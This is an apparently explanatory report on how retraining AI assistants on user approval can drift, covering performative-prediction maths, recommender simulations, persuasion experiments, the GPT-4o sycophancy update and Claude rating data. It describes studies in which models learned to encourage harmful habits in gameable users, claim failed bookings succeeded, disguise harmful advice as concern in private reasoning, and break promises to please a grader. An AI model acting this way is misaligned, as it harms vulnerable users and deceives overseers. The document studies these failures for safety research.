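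| Model | Value of $\theta$ | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$ | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.33$ | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, but it has the lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. With a person instead of a coin, the "optimal" model would be the one that made the person more predictable. So a company has to distinguish between a stable model, an optimal model, and a model that is good for its users.

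Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can still have the worst possible loss. In a simple case of the paper's main example, the model has one parameter, each round of retraining shrinks it by a quarter, and its loss after deployment is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, where lower is better. A model that starts at $\theta = 1$ has a loss of −0.25. After one round its loss is −0.14, and it gradually rises to 0, the worst possible value. The condition for convergence holds throughout, and each update makes the deployed model worse even though it is the best fit to the latest data. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated back and can't tell whether those ideas make sense outside it.

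*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) gives a less contrived example, in which a model predicts a single number and a higher prediction raises both the average outcome and its spread. If each extra unit in the prediction adds half a unit to the average and half a unit to the standard deviation, retraining settles on a model with twice the lowest achievable loss. With the right penalty on large predictions, retraining settles on the best model instead, but to set that penalty the company would have to estimate how strongly people respond.

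### What survives strong influence

Most of these convergence results need the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows it to be strong, but assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. If $h(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction for case $x$, the average outcome is

$$s(x) + b(x)\,h(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the stable part and $b(x)$ is the strength of the model's influence. In the burglary example, $s$ was 10 and $b$ was −0.2.

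If the developer trains on squared error, the best prediction for each case is its average outcome. The next model is therefore

$$h_{t+1}(x) = s(x) + b(x)\,h_t(x)$$

Retraining has reached a fixed point when the new prediction equals the old one, so $h = s + bh$, and

$$h(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1 - b(x)}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this point by $b$. Predictions therefore settle if $b$ is between −1 and 1.

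When influence is stronger than that, predictions can keep growing without limit. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes on average without the platform's influence, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing because the platform displays the video more prominently. If the first prediction is 2 minutes, retraining raises it to 5, then 9.5, then 16.25, and so on.

Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty of $\delta h^2$ to the loss so that large predictions cost more. The best prediction is then the average outcome divided by $1 + \delta$, and the fixed point becomes

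$$h(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1 + \delta - b(x)}$$

Predictions now converge whenever the size of $b$ is less than $1 + \delta$, so a large enough penalty makes them converge however strong the influence is. With a penalty of 1, the predicted watch time for the video settles at 4 minutes, which is too low because a prediction of 4 leads people to watch for 8. But a video with a stable part of 3 minutes would settle at 6, so the platform would still rank the two correctly. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute numbers, and that it can recover the ranking even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality.

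The penalty has to pull towards a fixed point. If the developer penalises the distance from the previous model instead, the video's predictions keep growing, by a factor of 1.25 each round rather than 1.5. Similarly, a developer can train each version of an assistant against a fixed reference or reset the reference every time.

Hardt's result also requires that every kind of case keep appearing in the data, though the deployed model may change how often each one appears. An assistant that never sends a certain type of response doesn't meet this condition, so selective labels can undermine the result.

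### Two groups that start with the same approval

Suppose 20% of users in each of two groups would approve of some kind of response if the model had no influence on them, so $s$ is 0.2 for both. In group A, each extra percentage point of predicted approval raises actual approval by 0.3 points, perhaps because the assistant delivers high-scoring answers more confidently. In group B, it raises approval by 0.8 points. The fixed points are

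$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.29 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8} = 1.0$$

If both predictions start at 20%, they change as follows:

| Rounds of retraining | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 36% |
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 5 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | 29% | 91% |
| Limit | 29% | 100% |

These numbers are invented for illustration. Real groups would be unlikely to reach 100% approval, because influence would probably weaken as approval rose. But the example shows how approval in the two groups could end up far apart even though the response has the same stable appeal to both. The predictions would also be accurate in the limit, so comparing predicted with actual approval in an audit would not reveal a problem.

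Hardt's reassurance about rankings depends on influence being the same everywhere, and the ranking can change if it varies. A response that 50% of group A would approve of without any influence settles at 71% approval. It ranks below a response that only 20% of group B would approve of without influence, because that one settles at 100%. A uniform penalty doesn't fix this. With $\delta$ at 0.5, the two groups in the table would still settle at different levels, 17% and 29%.

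Estimates for group B would also be noisier. Kabra and Patel show that if each round uses a fixed number of new examples, some of the random error carries over to the next round. In their simplest model, the variance settles at $1/(1-b^2)$ times the variance from one round's sampling, or about 1.1 times for group A and 2.8 times for group B.

The strength of the influence can be calculated from the same changes. Before rounding, group B's predictions go from 20% to 36% and then to 48.8%. The second increase is 80% of the first, so $b$ is 0.8, and subtracting 80% of the first prediction from the second leaves the stable 20%. Hardt shows that two rounds are enough to calculate both, as long as $s$ and $b$ don't change in the meantime. A company could use the result to discount approval that its own model produced. A model trained to maximise approval could also learn which users to influence.

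### Whether the stable part is benefit

The theorem requires only that the signal $s$ doesn't depend on the deployed model, and a user's liking for flattery can meet that condition as well as an answer's usefulness can. Hardt says that for watch time the stable signal "might" represent video quality. It might also represent how much the thumbnail appeals to bored people.

Suppose 15 points of the 20% stable approval come from responses that helped and 5 from flattery. At group B's fixed point, retraining has multiplied both by five, to 75 and 25 points, so the ratio is still three to one. Although retraining can remove the starting model's influence, it cannot separate the two sources of approval if the label is a thumbs-up.

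There is some evidence that what users approve of differs from what benefits them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and it changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot argued against it.

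A company that trained on those ratings would reward the misleading conversations. The experiment doesn't show whether participants preferred them because they already liked conspiracies or because the chatbot had persuaded them, so it can't separate $s$ from $bh$, but the label would be wrong in either case. Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, so a developer can limit the damage without better ratings.

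### Recommenders and preferences

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much real systems influence people. For recommenders, the clearest demonstration is still a simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the app to offer. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

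They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting users' tastes away from two baselines: their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by their tastes at the time and by each baseline.

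| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the content users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. An operator that measured only engagement would have called this a success. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised version's engagement as "slightly lower", but it was 30% lower than the unpenalised version's, and few operators would consider that a small drop.

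The simulation shows that a recommender can score higher by changing people's tastes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulation improves the score, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. Their penalty uses a model of how tastes change, trained on past interactions, so an operator could in principle check a new recommender for such effects before releasing it. They cite experiments with real users and evidence that changes in displayed content can affect mood, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

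### How much assistants change opinions

The evidence on how assistants affect people is better, and the effects in experiments can be large. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than championship debaters, professional canvassers and other people, apparently because they could supply more information more quickly. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

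But in these studies, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the wild. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion has to fit into ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform and had participants use it for four weeks before randomly assigning 3,160 of them to three groups:

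- The covert group used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero.

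The covert effect was smaller partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and later added news stories and conversation starters to create more openings. The chatbot still mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But rarity can't explain most of the gap. Adjusting for people who never received a persuasive message only doubles the covert estimate to 0.068, about a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more persuasive messages but weren't persuaded more. A passing mention is also a weaker argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt one.

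The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the survey came immediately after the overt conversation but weeks after some of the covert messages. In a separate test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

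That test may be a better guide to personal advice than the covert experiment. Most users rarely mention basic income, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a job has already raised the subject and wants an opinion. The assistant doesn't need to wait for an opening or hide an argument in an unrelated conversation. But people may hold firmer views about their own jobs than about social media, and the test didn't measure what anyone did afterwards.

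None of these experiments measured $b$ in Hardt's formula, which concerns approval of a response, not opinions on policy. A chatbot can change someone's mind and still annoy them. The covert group rated the platform as more biased than the control group did, and was 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. When Velez and colleagues replayed users' opening messages with the overt instruction, a reward model scored the overt replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Training on approval would therefore probably discourage both kinds of persuasion, at least when the chatbot argues against what the user believes.

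Users are more likely to approve of an assistant that agrees with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether conversations with AI could weaken or strengthen people's views on issues including housing and immigration. Conversations designed to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while those designed to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

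## How training can single out users whose approval is easily won

Most people who like an assistant to agree with them are not harmed by it, but some will give a thumbs-up to a response that hurts them, such as encouragement to place one more bet. Feedback is gameable when an assistant can win approval by harming or deceiving the person who gives it.

Having gameable feedback is different from being vulnerable. A man recovering from a gambling addiction is vulnerable, because one bad conversation could cost him his savings. But if he approves when the assistant talks him out of a bet and disapproves when it cheers him on, training on his ratings will make the assistant safer for people like him. A traveller with no such troubles, by contrast, may thank an assistant for booking her flight when the booking failed, because she can't see the error message. Anyone in her position would be fooled.

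*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons user feedback can be gamed. People like responses that support their views, they rate responses before the consequences arrive, they can't see everything the assistant does, and a few want to train it to misbehave. No user sees everything the assistant does, but some want validation more than others, so a model can learn to target them.

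### Why a small minority can be enough

The argument that training will target such users has three premises. Some users reward harmful responses more than good ones, their conversations contain clues to who they are, and the model can learn to answer them differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and everyone rates responses from 1 to 10, with these averages:

| How the assistant responds | Gameable users | Other users | All users |
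|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 6 | 8 | 7.96 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encouraging only with gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest rating, but it beats being careful with everyone by only 0.06 points, which nobody would notice in a company's overall figures. Training can still find it, because what matters is how responses compare within the same kind of conversation. If $x$ is all the text the model processes before it replies, the earlier formula for training against a reference model becomes

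$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of an encouraging response rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, when the text shows that the user is gameable, and fall by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, when it shows that the user isn't. These factors don't depend on the share of users who are gameable. But a rarer group supplies fewer examples, so the model may take longer to learn the pattern, or may never learn it from a small dataset.

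### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. There were no real users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, and two smaller models played the users and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The assistant held a batch of conversations, each with a new opening, and the simulated users rated them.
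2. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. Training made responses like the first group more likely and responses like the second less likely. The next round started from the updated assistant.

The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. At first, every simulated user was gameable.

| Conversation | What won approval | What the assistant learned to do |
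|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Help with a booking, using a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | A good experience after taking the risk | Play down the risk |
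| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the assistant did little harm, although it already agreed with users' politics fairly often and gave some bad advice about risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. A second training method produced similar results, but more slowly.

Two of the scenarios are somewhat contrived. A real booking tool works most of the time, and people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and their results don't measure how often it does.

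### Two gameable users in every hundred

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation wants encouragement to drink or gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated that scenario with a mixture of users. The assistant received background notes on each user, much like a chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The two groups rated responses differently.

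Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell, which is what the formula predicts when the clue is clear.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. They gave it two versions of an invented user who was tempted to return to drugs, changing only the character traits. The model encouraged one and discouraged the other. Its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, even though training never involved a scratchpad. A company that searched such reasoning for malicious intent would often find apparent concern for the user's welfare instead.

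### Safety data and filters

Mixing two public collections of safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm when Williams and colleagues tried it, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Probably few of the examples involved users with the traits that triggered the harmful behaviour. A flexible model can fit both the safety examples and the user feedback by behaving well in general and badly with the users who reward it.

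The researchers also used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried directing it with a plain instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The judge often let these conversations through, although it was given the failed booking and instructed that hiding errors was deceptive.

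The therapy-style and political conversations are more puzzling, because the assistant became harmful there even though the judge removed most of the bad examples. A likely explanation is that a gameable user still prefers the more indulgent of two acceptable responses. Each round of training then moves the assistant a little further toward indulgence, until it says things the judge would have rejected.

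Once discarded, those conversations also never count against the assistant, just as Composer's broken tool calls didn't. Williams and colleagues tried Cursor's fix, which was to train on the rejected examples as negative ones, but it didn't work reliably.

### How much a conversation gives away

A weakness of the 2% experiment is that the assistant could almost read from the notes whom to target. Williams and colleagues checked this in an appendix by replacing the descriptions of gullibility with other clues.

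| Clue | Result |
|---|---|
| Gameable users like red and the others like blue | The assistant learned to target them faster than before |
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message | It also learned faster |
| Faint hints in the user's message | It struggled with one turn of conversation but not with two |
| None, because both groups had identical openings | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with other users |

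So the assistant doesn't need to read that someone is gullible to single them out. The word "gullible" may even have made it slower to learn to do this, because a safety-trained model is probably more careful with a person described that way.

But half of the users in these checks were gameable, rather than 2%, and that share matters when the clue to who is gameable is unreliable. In the ratings example, encouragement gets a higher average rating than a careful reply only if the user's chance of being gameable is above 62.5%. Suppose 90% of gameable users and 10% of others write as if they want validation. If half of all users are gameable, someone who writes that way has a 90% chance of being gameable, so encouragement gets the higher average rating. If only 2% are gameable, the chance is about 16%, and a careful reply gets the higher average rating.

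If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 80 times as common among them as among others for training to favour targeting the users who show it. A favourite colour that perfectly separated the two groups would still be enough, but real people don't divide so cleanly. Williams and colleagues expected the 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users. Their experiments are evidence that training can target a small minority when the clue is strong, and can target from weak clues when the group is large. They didn't test a small minority with weak clues, which is probably the most realistic case.

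Longer conversations make that case easier for the assistant. If five independent hints are each three times as common among gameable users, the combination is 243 times as common among them, which is more than enough. Williams and colleagues mostly used conversations of one or two turns, because training became unstable when they tried up to ten. Real users reveal far more. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of Claude users who disclosed complete social isolation over roughly 20 to more than 200 exchanges. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions could read up to ten turns of history, so it had some of the information needed to learn that different people reward different things.

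Paid reviewers are harder to target because an assistant normally knows nothing about the reviewer who will judge its response. It can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that reviewers share.

### Whether simulated raters resemble people

All the ratings so far came from language models, which may reward things that people don't. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings from an earlier study of 1,500 people. They then had 530 of the same people compare the results with the original model without knowing which was which.

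People preferred the models trained on ratings. Those models were also more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Sycophancy was associated with higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for response length, though specific, concrete content had about twice the effect. This supports a mild form of the first premise, since flattery is much less serious than encouraging someone to use drugs.

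Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tailor a model to each person. One model learned from everybody's ratings together, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. The personalized model scored only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. That suggests the average user gains little from tailored responses, at least with about 45 ratings per person. But targeting 2% of users would also barely change the average, so the small gain doesn't rule out that some users could be targeted.

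The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did overall, but they were poor at predicting individuals:

| Who picked the favourite model | Agreement with the participant's own first choice |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user who read the participant's conversations | 40% |
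| The participant, judged by their separate ratings | 69% |

This is a serious limitation for research on targeting, because targeting depends on differences between individuals. Simulated users were also far more alike than real ones, which would make a group of them easier to recognise. Experiments like Williams and colleagues' can show what training does if gameable users exist and can be recognised, but not how many such users there are.

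Other simulations find that models can gain approval while becoming less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and vote share rose by 4.9% while disinformation rose by 22.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is more evidence that simulated audiences reward deception, but the study didn't test whether a model will single out particular people.

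### Larger models and a different training method

Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, but Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In the most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the original scenarios so that half the users in each were gameable, then measured how much more harmful each model became with those users than with the rest.

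Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-style conversations (rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap in harm), but more in the other two scenarios, advice on risky behaviour (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference by changing the advice scenario one step at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. When they also described the gameable users as vulnerable and gave both groups the same writing style, larger models became safer, as in the therapy scenario. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing that someone wants validation. A general-purpose assistant usually gets no such warning and has only the person's tone to judge by.

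The protection in the therapy scenario came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained models. Safety training makes harmful responses rare, and reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces.

The training method affects how well this works. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a large batch, so a single rare harmful response could become a positive example. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same user, so a harmful response could be reinforced only if it appeared among those five. Each model also wrote only about 3,000 responses during training, half of them to gameable users. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully would probably never have done so in that time, but it would produce about 100 harmful responses in a million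 to gameable users. The protection may therefore be much weaker for a popular assistant than for a model in a short experiment.

### Models that side with their grader

The assistants in these experiments may have learned only a habit, such as encouraging people who like red. A more general strategy would be to work out who is giving the score and what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in a much more capable model, OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

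The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos, because a model that is simply told what its grader rewards may recognise the test. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

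| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. Its beliefs about the grader therefore mattered mainly by making one copy honest, the one that had read that honesty was rewarded and that leadership wanted the task finished. In coding tests about style alone, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also followed the grader more strongly when its preference conflicted with that of users or leadership. Their behavior changed much less when users and leadership conflicted with each other.

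This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. The grader was also a program rather than a person. But when a company trains an assistant on thumbs ratings, the user is part of the grading process. A model that had learned to infer what its grader rewards might not need earlier examples of gamblers or lonely people, because it could work out from a new conversation what that user would approve of. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simple rules for pleasing users in chat.

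### Why average test scores miss the harm

Suppose an assistant behaves harmfully in 1% of conversations, and training raises that rate to 80% for the gameable 2% of users but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. In a random sample of conversations, the rate of harm rises only from 1% to 2.6%. A test that contains none of the clues that identify gameable users will show no change.

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users in the therapy scenario were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm to gameable users, so a company judging by the scores could easily have concluded that its remedy had worked.

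The tests missed the harm partly because none of them resembles a conversation with someone who is about to relapse. They measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, whether it praises a poem more when the user likes it, and how it completes sentences that might turn offensive. The bad behaviour also spread beyond the situations in training. A model trained only on advice about risky behaviour learned to lie about failed bookings.

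Testing a model before training doesn't help much in predicting whether it will become harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues found that three of their models started with no gap in harm between the two groups of users, yet one ended up worse than much smaller models. Most of the safety tests they examined also failed to predict the outcome. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which was strongly predictive in the advice scenario but not in the therapy one. With only 11 models, it's hard to tell whether sycophancy itself made the difference or was simply more common in larger models.

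A test on conversations like those in the training data would work better, but outsiders don't have that data. Even the company would have trouble detecting the subtler cases, because the judge model often failed to flag a gentle nudge away from a booking as deceptive.

### When the person harmed gives the thumbs-up

In predictive policing, the people harmed by a bad forecast don't control the labels used to train the model. Residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood didn't record the drug offences that brought the police there, and they have good reason to object. Their objections may not change the forecast, but they can alert a journalist or a city council.

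A user who gives gameable feedback both supplies the training label and suffers the harm. Cursor's argument that users will object when a model cheats is reasonable for broken code, but it doesn't apply to someone who wanted permission to gamble and got it. The traveller whose booking failed will complain eventually, but by then her thumbs-up may already be in the training data. A gambler's wife may notice the missing money without ever seeing the conversation.

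Targeting also makes harm harder to detect, because users who would object to a harmful response get a careful one and have nothing to report. The targeting was imperfect in the test with identical openings, where 20% of conversations with ordinary users turned harmful. In a real product, many of those users would have complained. A model that recognised gameable users more accurately would produce fewer complaints, even if it harmed just as many of them.

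## What users' ratings have favoured in deployed assistants

A gambler might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that encourages him to place one more bet. His rating accurately records that he liked the response, but it is a poor measure of whether the response was good for him. User approval is a proxy for benefit, and courts and child-welfare agencies also train their models on proxies. Courts care whether a defendant commits another crime but train on re-arrest, and agencies care whether a child is being mistreated but train on placement in foster care.

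*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the building of such a model into two steps. The developer first picks a recorded outcome to stand for the one they care about, then trains a model to predict the recorded outcome. Comparing the model's predictions with records held back from training can test only the second step, because the county's files don't record whether a child was in fact mistreated.

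### Why more ratings don't close the gap

Suppose 60% of users approve of response A and it benefits 40% of them, while 55% approve of response B and it benefits 50%. A company that collected 100 ratings of each and chose the one with more approval would pick B, the better response, about a quarter of the time by chance. With 10,000 ratings of each, it would pick A almost every time, because the extra ratings only make its estimate of approval more accurate.

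Corrections for missing and self-selected ratings have the same limit, since they too aim at a better estimate of approval. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child-welfare tools, in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry you about it. A perfect predictor of foster placement would still give a low score to a mistreated child whom the county never noticed. A perfect reward model would predict exactly which users enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant, and training on its scores would teach the assistant to give those users that praise.

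Most of the time, users probably approve of responses that benefit them. They like code that runs and dislike wrong train times. The damage from using approval as a proxy for benefit depends on how often the two differ in real use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is OpenAI's short-lived update to GPT-4o. Besides the reward signal built from thumbs ratings, it included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI gives this sequence:

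| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Offline tests looked good, and users in a small live test liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to all users. |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
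| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
| 2 May | OpenAI published its explanation. |

The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch harm to users who wanted reassurance. The live test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings.

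OpenAI is a good source for the update's contents, the test results and its own decisions. Its explanation of the cause, which it called an early assessment, is less certain. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's post doesn't mention retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to find out how much that signal mattered.

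The explanation is at least plausible, because harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, a new thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.5 points, and two other changes favour it by 0.3 points each. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1 points. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it reported that each of these had looked beneficial on its own.

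OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is compatible with the later post's explanation but puts more of the blame on ratings.

### What later reporting added

In November 2025, the New York Times published Hill and Valentino-DeVries' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's summary. According to The Decoder's account of the article, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a candidate model known internally as HH became the favourite because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management launched it anyway.

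OpenAI's post, by contrast, states that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put good numbers ahead of people's doubts, but the accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. Overruling a warning that the model was "slightly off" is much easier to excuse than overruling one that it was "too sycophantic". If return visits decided the launch, the model was selected twice, first on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during training and then on return visits, and the published evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

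The trouble also started before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, so the new thumbs signal can't be the whole cause. Ratings might still have contributed earlier, because OpenAI said in its first statement that it normally uses thumbs feedback to help shape its models.

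Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, so more evidence may come out. For now, the update is good evidence that a company can train and test a model on approval and soon regret releasing it. The update was live for less than a week, so it provides little evidence about drift over many rounds of retraining.

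### Which Claude conversations users approved of

Data on Claude cover a longer period. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential". These could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, an assistant might agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, or write every text that a woman sends to her boyfriend.

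Claude Opus 4.5 graded these risks in a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out the irrelevant ones. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

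The researchers examined 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than this average for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was similar across subject areas.

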